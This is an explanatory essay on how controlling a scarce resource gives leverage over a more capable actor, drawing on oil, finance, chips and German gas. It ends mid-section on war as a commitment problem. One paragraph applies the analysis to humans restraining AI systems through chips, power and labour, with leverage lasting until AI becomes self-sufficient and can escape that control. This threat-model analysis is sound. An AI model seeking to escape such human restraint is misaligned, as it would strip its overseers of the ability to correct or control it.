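# How long control of a scarce resource gives leverage over a more capable actor

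## What it means to have leverage through a resource

An actor that controls something a stronger actor needs can sometimes make the stronger one change course by withholding it. In October 1973, a group of Arab oil producers stopped shipping oil to the United States, which was sending weapons to Israel during Israel's war with Egypt and Syria. None of the producers could match the United States militarily or economically, but they kept up the embargo until March 1974. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The United States and the Oil Embargo*, they acted partly in retaliation and partly to gain leverage in the peace negotiations after the war.

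Economists, sociologists and political scientists describe situations like this one in different vocabularies, but four terms cover most of what their accounts share. Leverage is the ability to change what another actor does, or can do, by withholding something it needs. The controller is the actor that decides who gets the resource. The target is the actor that needs the resource and that the controller wants to influence or hold back. The target's outside option is what it can still achieve if it refuses the controller's demand and the controller cuts it off.

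The leverage a resource gives depends mostly on the target's outside option, meaning how well it could do without the resource. Suppose a country's economy produces 100 a year with the resource and 70 without it. Refusing a demand then costs the country 30 a year, and a government that looked only at these numbers would accept any demand that cost it less than 30 a year and reject any that cost more. Neither side's military strength enters this calculation. If the country finds a mediocre replacement that raises its output without the resource from 70 to 90, the most the controller can demand falls to 10 a year, even though it still owns all of the resource.

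### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave this idea its standard form. Richard Emerson, a sociologist, argued that saying X has power is empty unless one adds over whom, and he faulted his colleagues for treating power as something a person or group simply has. He proposed the equation Pab = Dba, in which the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. He defined power as the amount of resistance by B that A could potentially overcome. B's dependence rises with how much B wants the things that A can provide or block, and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to use the alternatives. Emerson used the word "proportional" for both relationships but committed himself only to their directions, and left it to experiments to determine the exact formula.

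The equation also applies in reverse, Pba = Dab, because the controller usually needs something from the target too, as oil exporters need customers. Anything the controller needs and the target can withhold in return is counter-leverage. Emerson called the difference between the two quantities the power advantage. He insisted that equal dependence does not cancel power out, because two actors who badly need each other can each strongly influence the other.

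Emerson's claim that unequal power relations are unstable matters most for the question of duration. The stronger party is tempted to use its advantage, and doing so gives the weaker party a reason to escape the other's control. Emerson derived four ways the balance can shift back. The weaker party can want the resource less, cultivate other sources, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, or join with others in the same position so that the stronger party has nobody else to deal with. In one of his examples, a single lender faces many home builders, all of them "ready" for a second lender to appear.

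Emerson distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party learns to mind the demand less. That makes compliance more comfortable but doesn't change the dependence, so the next demand can be just as large.

The direct evidence for the theory was modest. Emerson reported two experiments in which people conformed more to a group when they had more invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them. Both results fit the definition of dependence, but conformity in small groups is very different from oil policy.

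### Trade, adjustment and networks

The economist Albert Hirschman had reached a related idea by studying international trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). His "influence effect" is the political hold a dominant state gains by arranging its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself. The state steers trade towards smaller countries, they come to rely on it, and it can then demand concessions for continuing. The book "sank like a stone", according to Barry Eichengreen (*Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*), and only much later came to be seen as the start of the field now known as geoeconomics.

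In Hirschman's account, the controller is the larger country, and its size helps it. If trade worth 10 passes between an economy of 1,000 and an economy of 50, stopping it affects 1 per cent of the larger economy and 20 per cent of the smaller one. A weak controller facing a strong target has this ratio against it, and can overcome it only by selling something whose absence does far more damage than its price suggests. Oil is an example, because lorries stop running without it.

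The damage from a cut-off also changes with time. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity, the damage a country suffers before it has changed its policies in response to a shock, from vulnerability, the damage that remains after it has adjusted as well as it can. Two countries that import the same share of their oil may be equally sensitive to an embargo, but the one with undeveloped oilfields of its own is less vulnerable. In the invented economy of 100, a cut-off might reduce output to 60 in the first year and let it recover to 95 by the fifth. The controller could extract up to 40 from a target that considers only the first year, and up to 5 from one that has already adjusted. Early shortages are therefore a poor guide to later leverage.

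*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that traffic in global networks concentrates in a few hubs, because newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, and well-connected firms learn faster than the rest. Keohane and Nye had expected lopsided dependence to even out as new connections filled the gaps. A state with legal or physical authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect") or shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect"). More generally, a chokepoint is any point in a supply chain or network where one actor or a small group controls nearly all the supply.

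Their history of SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions, shows how this happens without anyone planning it. In the 1970s the New York bank that later became Citibank was building its own messaging system. European banks and American rivals worried about having to depend on it, so they built SWIFT together as an alternative. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977, and about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it by 2016. The banks sought an alternative, as Emerson would predict of a dependent party, but the hub they created gave the United States and its European allies far more leverage than the New York bank would have had.

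To get leverage from a hub on its territory, a government also needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub's operator, and where several states share jurisdiction, they have to agree. Farrell and Newman find that the United States could use the internet's hubs for surveillance but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off from them. They describe their two case histories as a plausibility probe, which is fair because the histories show the mechanism at work but don't establish how often it works. They also exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers from their argument and concede that networks may change in the longer term. That narrows their disagreement with Keohane and Nye to how long such change takes, which neither side estimates in years.

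In *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability*, Claas Mertens analyzes chokepoints at the level of single products rather than networks. A firm may make one product that is a potent chokepoint and another that customers can easily replace. A country that is strong in chips or rich in minerals may therefore control several strong chokepoints or none. Mertens traces chokepoints to four sources: network effects, a technological lead, raw materials found in few places, and a buyer so dominant that sellers depend on it.

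### Coercion and denial

Emerson's definition of power leaves out part of leverage because it applies only when A makes a demand that B would rather refuse. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, is similarly narrow, defining weaponized interdependence as a condition that lets an actor gain a bargaining advantage from its place in a network. But a controller may have nothing to bargain about. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of the communications infrastructure behind international trade, and, as Farrell and Newman recount, it drew up plans to use that position to disrupt its enemies' economies without needing them to agree to anything.

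Coercion means threatening a cut-off to obtain a concession. Denial means withholding the resource to keep the target weaker, regardless of what it concedes. The oil embargo was mainly coercion, and American export controls on AI chips began largely as denial. A single policy can mix the two, but coercion and denial fail for different reasons.

Coercion works only if the target would rather meet the demand than lose the resource. With the numbers used earlier, a target that would lose 30 from the cut-off has reason to make a concession worth 20 but not one worth 40, however firmly the controller holds the resource. The target also has to believe that refusing will bring the cut-off and that conceding will prevent it. The second belief is harder to create. A party that gives in to one demand is still dependent afterwards, as Emerson pointed out, and so open to the next. If it expects a string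 of demands, it may do better to refuse the first and put up with the shortage, so coercion can fail even when the embargo cuts off the supply completely.

Denial works without the target's consent or trust. It requires only that the target stay behind, so any leak or substitute weakens it. If the target's output climbs from 70 back to 95, denial has nearly failed, although a threat to take away the last 5 might still win a small concession. Because the target can't end denial by making concessions, it can put any effort it might have put into negotiating into escaping its dependence instead. Denial also conflicts with bargaining, because a controller that resumes supply in return for a concession gives the target what denial was meant to withhold.

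### How leverage ends

Leverage can run out in at least six ways, and several of them can be under way at once.

- Substitution: the target finds or makes something else that does the job. Germany responded to Britain's hold on undersea telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless. The time to substitute runs from the day the target starts trying, which may be years before any cut-off.
- Diversion: the target gets the controlled resource itself, through smuggling, theft, front companies or third countries.
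- Workarounds: the target reaches the same end with less of the resource, or gains access without possession, for instance by renting computers that stand in another country.
- Defection among controllers: where several actors share control, each can profit by selling while the others hold back.
- Retaliation or seizure: the target withholds something the controller needs, or takes the resource by force.
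- The controller gives way. Withholding a product costs its seller money, and governments change their minds or lose elections.

Emerson's four balancing operations cover part of this list. Substitution matches his search for other sources, and some workarounds resemble his option of wanting the resource less. Theft and conquest have no obvious place in a theory about people who keep dealing with each other. One could count them as ways of getting the resource outside the relationship, which would mean that a target able to seize it was never very dependent. That reading is consistent, but it means one can't judge dependence without also judging the military balance.

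The ways leverage ends also affect one another. Smuggling can begin within weeks, while building a new industry may take a decade, and a target that can smuggle enough is under less pressure to build one. A leaky embargo may therefore last longer than a tight one, though it achieves less while it lasts.

### What a stronger target changes

A target can be more capable than the controller in several ways. It may invent faster, which shortens the time to substitute. It may hide its activities better, which helps diversion. It may also be able to retaliate harder or wait longer. A target can have some of these advantages without the others. In 1973, the United States had overwhelming force and world-class engineers, but its voters were not used to queueing for petrol. A closed dictatorship might be able to wait longer but lack the engineers.

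Strength can also increase dependence. The United States depended on foreign oil in large part because its economy was so large. American oil demand approached 15 million barrels a day by 1970, according to CSIS's *The Arab Oil Embargo* (2013), while domestic production peaked at just over 9 million.

Whether states can restrain a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling chips depends on these mechanisms. Developers train and run AI models mainly on specialised chips. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* treats dependency as one of three reasons for a government to regard an asset as strategic, and applies the same reasoning to technologies from oil to AI. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated AI's suppliers are, using an index that reaches 10,000 when a market has a single seller. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, the advanced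 packaging of chips 8,100, and production of the metal gallium, nearly all of it in one country, close to 9,800. Use of the leading AI models themselves scores only about 1,150. Because each of these inputs is a small part of the final cost, Akimitsu concludes that losing an input altogether is a much greater danger to a buyer than paying more for it.

Such scores measure the current market, not how quickly a determined buyer could become a producer. Akimitsu's own evidence on minerals suggests that some of these positions could be challenged. Gallium is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores, so its production is concentrated where companies built refineries, and other countries could build them too.

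The other question is whether people can restrain AI systems by controlling the chips, electricity, repairs and human physical labour those systems need. Here the target would be the AI, and the leverage would last until AI became self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and machines could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. The historical targets were states, firms and individuals, and none could out-think its controllers at nearly everything. Their record is therefore a better guide to how a target escapes than to how quickly such an AI would. The controllers would also be unusual, because the governments and companies supplying the AI's needs would be competing with each other to profit from it.

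## How much leverage a controller has: market share and ease of replacement

In the invented economy that produced 100, the controller's leverage depended on how much the economy could still produce after a cut-off, which was 70. Nobody can observe that number for a real country until a cut-off happens, so economists estimate it from how much of the supply the controller can withhold and how easily the target can replace it. Politicians and company bosses tend to guess, and many in Germany made bad guesses in 2022.

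### A measure of power from trade data

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) measures the same gap in profits. It defines a controller's power over a country as what the country's producers earn with all their inputs, minus what they would earn if they refused a demand and lost everything the controller supplies. It assumes producers rearrange their purchases as well as they can, so the measure describes the medium run and leaves out the disruption of the first months.

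The elasticity of substitution measures ease of replacement. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs buyers use when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 per cent. Buyers switch readily at an elasticity of 6, but at zero they need the inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels.

In simpler letters than the original, the measure is:

Power = β/(1 − β) × Σ { w/(1 − h) × ln[1 − m + m × (1 − c)^((h − 1)/(e − 1))] }

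The sum (Σ) runs over two sectors, finance and everything else, and ln is the natural logarithm. For each sector:

- w is the sector's share of the target's total spending on inputs
- m is the share of that spending that goes to foreign suppliers
- c is the share of the foreign supply that the controller can cut off
- e is the elasticity of substitution between one foreign supplier and another
- h is the elasticity between home and foreign suppliers, which Clayton and colleagues set at half of e

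The remaining symbol, β, measures returns to scale. The model uses a value of 0.8, so β/(1 − β) equals 4 and a 1 per cent rise in the cost of inputs lowers profits by about 4 per cent. The result is in log points of profit, which are close to percentages when small. Profits are only part of national income (a fifth, in one version of the model), so the loss to the whole country is much smaller.

### Why the last few per cent of supply matter most

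When the controller withdraws, the effective price of the foreign basket rises by a factor of (1/(1 − c))^(1/(e − 1)), where c is the controller's share and e is the elasticity of substitution. The important term is 1 − c, the share left in other hands. Increasing control from 85 to 95 per cent cuts what the target can still buy elsewhere from 15 per cent to 5.

The table applies the formula to finance in an average country, which spends 5 per cent of its input budget on financial services and buys 17 per cent of those abroad. The elasticity between foreign suppliers is 1.78, the value Clayton and colleagues use for finance.

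| Share of foreign finance the controller can cut | Price of the foreign basket multiplied by | Power (log points of profit) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| 85% | 11 | 9.2 |
| 95% | 47 | 15.6 |
| 99% | 366 | 26.3 |

Raising control from 85 to 95 per cent adds about twice as much power as raising it from zero to 50 per cent. Power rises more steeply with control when the elasticity is low. The paper uses an elasticity of 6 for goods and other services, and at that value the same increase from 85 to 95 per cent raises the price multiple only from about 1.5 to 1.8.

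A small alternative supplier can therefore help the target a lot. Clayton and colleagues give the example of Russia, which began preparing for financial sanctions after it seized Crimea in 2014. On one reading of poor data, the share of Russia's imported financial services supplied by the United States and its allies fell from about 93 to 84 per cent, and their financial power over Russia roughly halved. By the formula, the fall in share explains a loss of about a third of that power, and the rest of the loss came from Russia buying less finance abroad. Other data series show a much smaller shift, and Clayton and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

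Leverage rises steeply near total control partly because the model uses a constant elasticity, which treats the last units of a vanishing input as being as hard to replace as the first. With the values used for finance, the loss grows without limit as control approaches 100 per cent, which the authors accept is unrealistic at the extreme. The elasticity is also uncertain. An allied coalition controls 78 per cent of an average country's foreign finance, which gives it power of 7.2 log points at an elasticity of 1.78 but only 2.2 at an elasticity of 3.

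### American finance and Chinese manufacturing

For 2019, the paper puts American power over Mexico at 13.8 log points, of which finance contributes 3.8. American power over Britain is 3.0, more than half of it from finance. Chinese power relies much less on finance, which contributes less than 0.1 of China's 6.8 log points over Vietnam.

America's financial power depends heavily on its allies. The United States alone supplies an average of 22 per cent of the financial services that other countries import, which is low on the flat part of the curve. The 78 per cent figure requires the euro area, Britain, Japan and others to join in. China supplies an average of 5 per cent of other countries' imported finance and 12 per cent of their other imports. The 12 per cent figure combines all goods, so it doesn't show near-monopolies like the one in gallium.

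Neither China nor the United States has much power over the other by this measure, because both produce so much at home. China's power over the United States is 1.0, and America's over China is 0.6. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, instead rank the United States as the more powerful of the two. They simulated ending trade between each of the 3,160 pairs among 80 economies and compared the losses on the two sides. The United States was the stronger side in all 79 of its pairs. Ending its trade with China would reduce China's economic activity by 1.4 per cent and its own by 0.6 per cent.

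The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Bhattathiripad and Veetil hold prices fixed, as in the initial shock of a trade cut-off, and count lost customers as well as lost supplies. Lost sales to final buyers account for nearly two-fifths of China's damage. Clayton and colleagues count only lost supplies, after the economy has adjusted. Their number is better for judging how much a supplier can demand by withholding a resource, while the simulated cut-offs better show which side would suffer more if trade stopped altogether.

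### Germany without Russian gas

These are all estimates for cut-offs that have not happened, but Germany did lose its Russian gas in 2022. It had been buying 55 per cent of its gas from Russia, mostly through pipelines, and had no terminal of its own for gas arriving by ship. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) compared the outcome with the forecasts. In March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, they and several co-authors had predicted that a cut-off would reduce output by 1 to 3 per cent in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted a loss of 6 to 12 per cent.

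Much of the disagreement was about the elasticity. In the simplest model the economy combines gas with everything else, and output as a fraction of normal is:

(a × g^((s − 1)/s) + 1 − a)^(s/(s − 1))

Here a is gas's share of costs, g is the fraction of the gas still available and s is the elasticity of substitution between gas and other inputs. Moll and colleagues set a at 1 per cent because gas made up roughly that share of national spending before the crisis (another of their calculations uses 1.2 per cent). If s = 0.05 and the gas supply is cut by 20 per cent, then g = 0.8 and the exponent (s − 1)/s is −19. 0.8 to the power −19 is about 69.4. Multiplying by 0.01 and adding 0.99 gives 1.68, and raising that to the power −1/19 gives 0.973, a loss of 2.7 per cent.

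| Cut in gas | Output lost, s = 0 | s = 0.05 | s = 0.1 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% | 18% | 0.7% |

At zero elasticity, the cost share doesn't matter, and a cut in even the cheapest input can reduce the economy's output by the same percentage. A little flexibility prevents most of the damage from a 20 per cent cut because gas is such a small cost, but it gives much less protection against a 50 per cent cut. When elasticity is above zero, the cost share does affect the loss, and doubling it to 2 per cent raises the loss from a 20 per cent cut to about 4.5 per cent.

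A whole economy has more ways to cope with a gas shortage than any one plant in it. Industry leaders insisted that their plants could not do without gas, and they may have been right about a particular furnace in a particular month. But the chemical company BASF cut production of ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, at its main German site and used ammonia from its plants abroad and from other producers. Factories that needed ammonia could therefore carry on, even though nobody had found a way to make it without gas.

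### What happened

Russia cut flows through its main pipeline to Germany to 40 per cent in June 2022, then to about 20 per cent, and stopped them on 31 August. Explosions destroyed the pipeline in September. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germans used about 20 per cent less gas than in the same months of 2019–21. Industry cut its use by 26 per cent and households by 17 per cent.

German GDP grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and stagnated through the first three quarters of 2023. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, metals and paper fell by close to 20 per cent, but the damage did not spread down the supply chain the way pessimists had feared. These industries made up about 16 per cent of industrial production, so their fall alone would have lowered total industrial production by about 3 per cent. If production had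 required inputs in fixed proportions, all of industry would have shrunk by about 26 per cent.

Spending on gas provides another check. In the simple model with s = 0.05, a 20 per cent cut would have raised the price so much that gas took up about 40 per cent of national spending. The actual share peaked at around 4 per cent, which fits an elasticity nearer 0.14 and a loss of about half a per cent. This inference is rough because Germany bought gas in a European market and didn't face the shortage alone. Hamilton (2023), in *Discussion of "The Power of Substitution"*, also noted that gas prices had risen less than expected.

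### How far the German case generalises

Growth figures don't show what a cut-off cost, because nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown otherwise. Moll and colleagues reply that, because actual growth was near zero, a 12 per cent loss would mean the economy would otherwise have grown by 12 per cent, which they call absurd. Their argument rules out the worst forecasts but not intermediate ones. Krebs and Weber (2024), in *Can Price Controls be Optimal?*, put the one-year loss from the whole energy crisis at 4 per cent, above the optimists' range and below the pessimists'. Both teams were assessing their own earlier work, and Tom Krebs had produced one of the 12 per cent forecasts.

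The weather is a weaker objection. The winter of 2022/23 was slightly colder on average than the previous four. Heating needs in 2022 as a whole were a little below the long-term trend, but that explains only 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours of gas that Germany saved that year. Europe also had bad luck, because faults in French nuclear reactors and a drought that reduced hydropower kept gas-fired power stations running when they might otherwise have burned less gas.

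*The Power of Substitution* and its critics agree that policy mattered more. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, pointed out that forecasts of this type assume governments let high prices reduce demand. Germany mostly did. For example, if a household that normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours saw its price rise from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, the government paid it the difference between 25 and 12 cents on 80 per cent of its past use, or €1,040, however much it used now. The household therefore still saved 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour it didn't use. A price cap at 12 cents would have cut that saving to 12 cents.

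Germany's access to replacement gas is the hardest feature to carry over to other cases. Germany lost Russian supplies equal to 41 per cent of its earlier consumption and partly replaced them with extra imports equal to about a third of that consumption. Without those imports, the simple model implies a loss of 25 per cent of output at an elasticity of s = 0.05, or just under 4 per cent at 0.14. Norway sent more gas by pipeline, and Europe outbid other buyers for shipments of liquefied gas. Moll and colleagues present this as the insurance that open markets provide. It works for a rich country that other suppliers are willing to serve. A controller with 95 per cent of world supply, or with a coalition behind it, would leave its target far less to buy.

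Some industries have not recovered. Energy-intensive production was still 15.2 per cent lower in March 2026 than in February 2022, and industrial production as a whole was down 9.5 per cent, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Energy-intensive industries in Germany see 15-percent production fall*. Chemical Processing's *German energy intensive sectors face job losses amid rising costs* (2026) reports that these sectors lost about 53,200 jobs, or 6.3 per cent. The cut-off is not the only cause of the chemical industry's troubles, which DW also blames on regulation, a weak economy and foreign competition. Still, Germany easily replaced its own ammonia with imports, which saved its other factories but also gave chemical companies less reason to keep producing at home.

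Russia had leverage over Germany before it cut off any gas, because German leaders believed high estimates of how much the country needed it. The government declined to embargo Russian gas, and many observers thought fear of a cut-off also softened its support for Ukraine. On 31 March 2022, BASF's chief executive warned publicly that losing the gas could destroy Germany's prosperity. Four weeks later, Hassan found, the company told investors that it could halve its gas use without disaster. Companies that had bet on cheap Russian gas had a strong incentive to exaggerate how much Germany needed it.

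The German government's defenders reply that the gas bought between April and August got the country through the winter. Moll and colleagues calculate that those purchases equalled about 40 per cent of Germany's storage capacity. Storage was still about 65 per cent full when the winter ended, so an embargo from 1 April would have left it about 25 per cent full. They hold consumption and other imports constant, and concede that an earlier cut-off would probably have raised prices and the economic cost.

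## How long leverage lasts: time, patience and shifting power

Russia's threat to cut off Germany's gas was much weaker at the end of August 2022 than in March, because Germany had used the months between to find other suppliers and fill its gas storage. A threat like this is stronger the longer the target would need to replace the resource, and a small invented model shows by how much.

### A model of the waiting time

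Suppose a target loses v a year if the controller cuts it off. The target can pay a one-off cost of K at the start to build a substitute, which completely replaces the resource T years later. The discount rate, r, measures impatience. At 5 per cent, 100 due in a year is worth about 95 today.

A target that refuses a demand loses v a year for T years and pays K as well. In today's money this comes to:

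v × (1 − e^(−rT))/r + K

This is the largest one-off concession worth making to keep the supply permanently. If v = 100, K = 100, r = 5 per cent and T = 10 years, then e^(−0.5) is 0.607 and the lost years are worth 100 × 0.393/0.05 = 787. Adding K gives a maximum concession of 887.

If the demand is for a yearly payment, c, the target can pay while it builds a substitute and stop when the substitute is ready. Paying forever costs c/r. Building the substitute and paying until it is ready costs K + c × (1 − e^(−rT))/r. Paying forever is cheaper only if c is at most rK × e^(rT), which is 8.2 a year when T is ten years. A target asked for 50 a year will pay, since a cut-off would cost it 100 a year, but it will start building the substitute immediately and stop paying in year ten.

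| Time to substitute | Largest one-off concession | Largest yearly payment made for good | Value to the controller of 100 a year until the substitute is ready | Value to the controller of the payment made for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 887 | 8.2 | 787 | 165 |
| 2 years | 290 | 5.5 | 190 | 111 |
| 6 months | 149 | 5.1 | 49 | 103 |

The lasting payment does not depend on v, the harm a cut-off would do. A target that can build a substitute won't keep paying much more than the yearly interest on the substitute's cost, so large demands last only until the substitute is ready.

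The last two columns suggest when a controller should make the larger demand. With a ten-year wait, taking 100 a year and eventually losing the target is worth far more than taking 8.2 a year indefinitely. With a six-month wait, the modest demand is worth twice as much as the larger one. The two are worth the same at a wait of about 13 months, if the controller discounts the future at the same 5 per cent.

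### What changes without the assumptions

The figure of 887 assumes that the controller takes the concession and makes no further demands. A target that expects another demand later will build the substitute anyway, so it will concede at most 787 for ten years without another demand, and at most 98 if it expects the next demand in a year.

The model also treats T as certain. If the substitute is equally likely to take two years or 18, the largest one-off concession falls from 887 to 789, because losses in distant years count for less. The 789 figure assumes a government that cares only about the average outcome, and one that is especially worried about the 18-year case might concede more.

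With a ten-year wait, the target never builds the substitute if its cost, K, exceeds about 1,213. The target would rather live with the shortage, so the leverage is permanent and worth up to 2,000.

Impatience greatly affects how long a target stays dependent. In the ten-year case, doubling the target's discount rate to 10 per cent raises the yearly payment it will make indefinitely from 8.2 to 27.2, although it lowers the one-off concession to 732. A government that thinks mainly about the next election may therefore keep paying a charge that a more patient one would end by building an alternative.

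Sellers' patience also affects the price they can get. *On Coase and Hotelling* (Montero and Liski, 2009) studies many competing sellers of an exhaustible resource facing a single large buyer. Suppose extraction costs 20 a unit, the substitute costs 100, and the stock will run out in ten years. The last unit sells for 100, because the buyer needs the substitute once it is gone. Anyone selling today could wait for that price, so they won't accept less than 20 + 80 × e^(−10r), where r is the discount rate. That is about 69 at a rate of 5 per cent and 49 at 10 per cent. With no discounting, the sellers get the full 100 even without a cartel. The buyer can push the price down only by spreading out its purchases, which delays the switch to the substitute.

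Substitutes usually arrive gradually rather than on a fixed date. Jaakkola (2012), in *Green Technologies and the Protracted End to the Age of Oil*, modelled an oil importer that gradually lowers the cost of clean fuels, starting the research before those fuels can compete. At first the exporter restricts supply and the price climbs, as it would without the threat. Later the substitute, which keeps getting cheaper, caps the price and forces supply up again. The exporter's leverage shrinks year by year, and the exporter loses some of it before anyone has switched.

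### Paying the target to stay dependent

A controller that wants to keep its target dependent has to make staying worthwhile. Gerlagh and Liski (2011), in *Strategic Resource Dependence*, analyzed this problem for a seller with a finite stock, such as an oil exporter, when the buyer can order a substitute at any time but has to wait for it. In the standard theory of exhaustible resources, which goes back to Harold Hotelling in 1931, supply falls as the stock runs down. Gerlagh and Liski found that supply instead rises until the buyer decides to switch.

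This is because the buyer has to rely on the remaining stock until the substitute arrives. Suppose 100 units remain and the substitute takes ten years. A buyer that orders it now can use 10 units a year while it waits. If the buyer delays until only 60 units remain, it can use only 6 a year. Delay becomes more dangerous as the stock shrinks, so the seller has to supply more in the meantime to make up for the added danger. *Strategic Resource Dependence*, the working-paper version (Gerlagh and Liski, 2008), emphasizes the scarcity the buyer suffers later, during the transition.

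The result depends on how the substitute behaves. In *Strategic Resource Dependence with Learning-by-Doing in the Substitute*, Bahel and Chakravorty (2020) assumed that the substitute gets cheaper the more the buyer uses it, as solar panels have. Hotelling's pattern then returned, with supply falling and the price rising. They attribute this to their assumption that the substitute is available immediately, but they also say the pattern holds when the substitute is delayed, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

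Learning by use also lowers what the seller can charge. If solar energy costs 100 a unit and using a unit now saves 15 in later costs, a far-sighted buyer will switch from oil to solar once oil costs more than 85.

Harstad and Liski (2012), in *Games and Resources*, looked at a substitute that might never arrive. In their two-period model, the buyer can raise the chance of getting one by spending more on research. It spends more than is best for buyer and seller together, because it counts the payments it would avoid as a gain, even though the seller would lose the same amount. A seller that moves first can discourage the research by saving more of its stock for the second period, because the buyer then expects cheap supplies if the research fails. This seller gives up some income to stay needed, as does Gerlagh and Liski's, which keeps its customer by supplying generously now.

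### When the controller hides how much is left

Unlike all these models, *Cake-Eating with Private Information* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2014) assumes that only the seller knows how large the stock is. A seller with plenty left can show it by supplying a lot, because a seller with little left would lose too much by supplying as much. The buyer puts off ordering the substitute as long as these supplies continue. When the stock falls below a certain level, the seller abruptly supplies less, and the buyer orders the substitute. Until it arrives, the seller charges what it likes for the remaining stock.

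The buyer foresees the break but doesn't know when it will come, so it insists on generous terms beforehand. Until the break, supplies and the buyer's estimate of the remaining stock both stay constant while the actual stock dwindles. The buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from steady deliveries about when the break will come.

Gerlagh and Liski use the model to explain why an oil exporter might exaggerate its reserves, even though a belief in scarcity would raise the price. If the exporter seems likely to run out, its customers have a reason to switch to a substitute. Adel al-Jubeir, a Saudi foreign policy adviser, expressed a similar worry about price in 2007, saying that overly expensive oil would "encourage the development of alternative energy sources".

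Their other example is Chilean nitrate, the source of much of the world's fertiliser until chemists learned to make a replacement from the air. Buyers left Chile so completely that a large part of a cheap, easily mined deposit stayed in the ground, as would be expected if they had hurried to switch. Both examples illustrate the argument but do not test it. Governments that feared a wartime blockade had reason to hurry whatever they believed about Chile's reserves, and Gerlagh and Liski do not claim that their results hold in general.

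### Why using leverage shortens it

A target that pays little and expects no trouble has no reason to build a substitute, but a cut-off or a serious threat gives it one. Once the target in the ten-year example has paid for its substitute, the most it will concede for supplies in the meantime falls from 787 on the first day to 442 after five years, 190 after eight and nothing after ten. Lifting the embargo doesn't restore the supplier's leverage, because the target has already spent the money.

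The target may also start building a substitute before any cut-off. Suppose it sees a fixed chance each year of a permanent cut-off, and compares building now with building only once the cut-off comes. If the substitute takes ten years to build, an annual risk of just under 1 per cent is enough to justify building now. The threshold rises to just under 3 per cent if it takes two years, and to between 10 and 11 per cent if it takes six months. Targets should therefore prepare even when the annual risk is low if the controller has a lot of leverage over them. Many don't, as Germany's reliance on Russian gas showed. One reason is that the government that pays for a substitute is often out of office by the time it is needed.

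Clayton and colleagues, who base their measure of power on the shares of supply a controller can withhold, also modelled how targets prepare. In their basic version, countries choose their policies before the controller makes its demands. In a hypothetical example, a country's banks earn 100 using the controller's payment system. They earn 70 if the controller cuts them off while the country's own system is small and neglected. If the country had relied on its own system all along, it would have improved with use and the banks would earn 80.

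The controller can demand the whole difference of 30, which leaves the banks with 70. A government that expects this bans the foreign system and gets 80, and the controller gets nothing. In the paper's basic model every country imposes such a ban, although all of them would be better off sharing one system that nobody used for coercion.

If the controller could commit itself to taking no more than 10, the banks would keep 90, the country would stay, and the controller would get 10 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that a controller gains by committing itself to a small enough share of what its targets earn. They suggest that this is one reason powerful states set up international organisations whose rules restrain them. On this view, the threats by China under Xi Jinping and the United States under Donald Trump harm both countries, because other governments respond by reducing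 their dependence on them.

The complete break is an extreme result, and in the paper's more general model countries only tend toward it. The paper also assumes that the controller can bind itself. This is a strong assumption for a great power, which can leave an organisation or ignore its rules. If it can drop a promise at will, the other countries are as exposed as before.

A greedy controller seems to do better in the table earlier in this section (787 against 165) because the demand there surprises a target that has not prepared. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the targets expect the demand and act before it comes. A controller can gain a great deal from one unexpected demand, but that demand gives every other country that depends on the controller a reason to start building alternatives.

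### Why a controller might act early

A controller whose leverage is running out may try to exchange it for a promise of later payments. Suppose the target is two years from finishing its substitute and would give up to 190 to keep its supply until then. If it can spare only 40 a year, two years of payments are worth 76. The other 114 would have to come after the substitute is ready, when the target no longer has a reason to pay. This is a commitment problem, because an actor that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms.

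The idea comes from the study of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. One of its answers is that a rising state can't make a binding promise not to use its future strength. The declining state may then prefer to fight while its chances are good, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other or wants a war, and even if the declining state doesn't expect an attack.

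Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than the surplus that peace would save. Suppose two states share 100 a year, and each values a payment next year at 95 per cent of the same payment now, so the whole stream is worth 2,000. A war would destroy a fifth of it and leave the winner 1,600.

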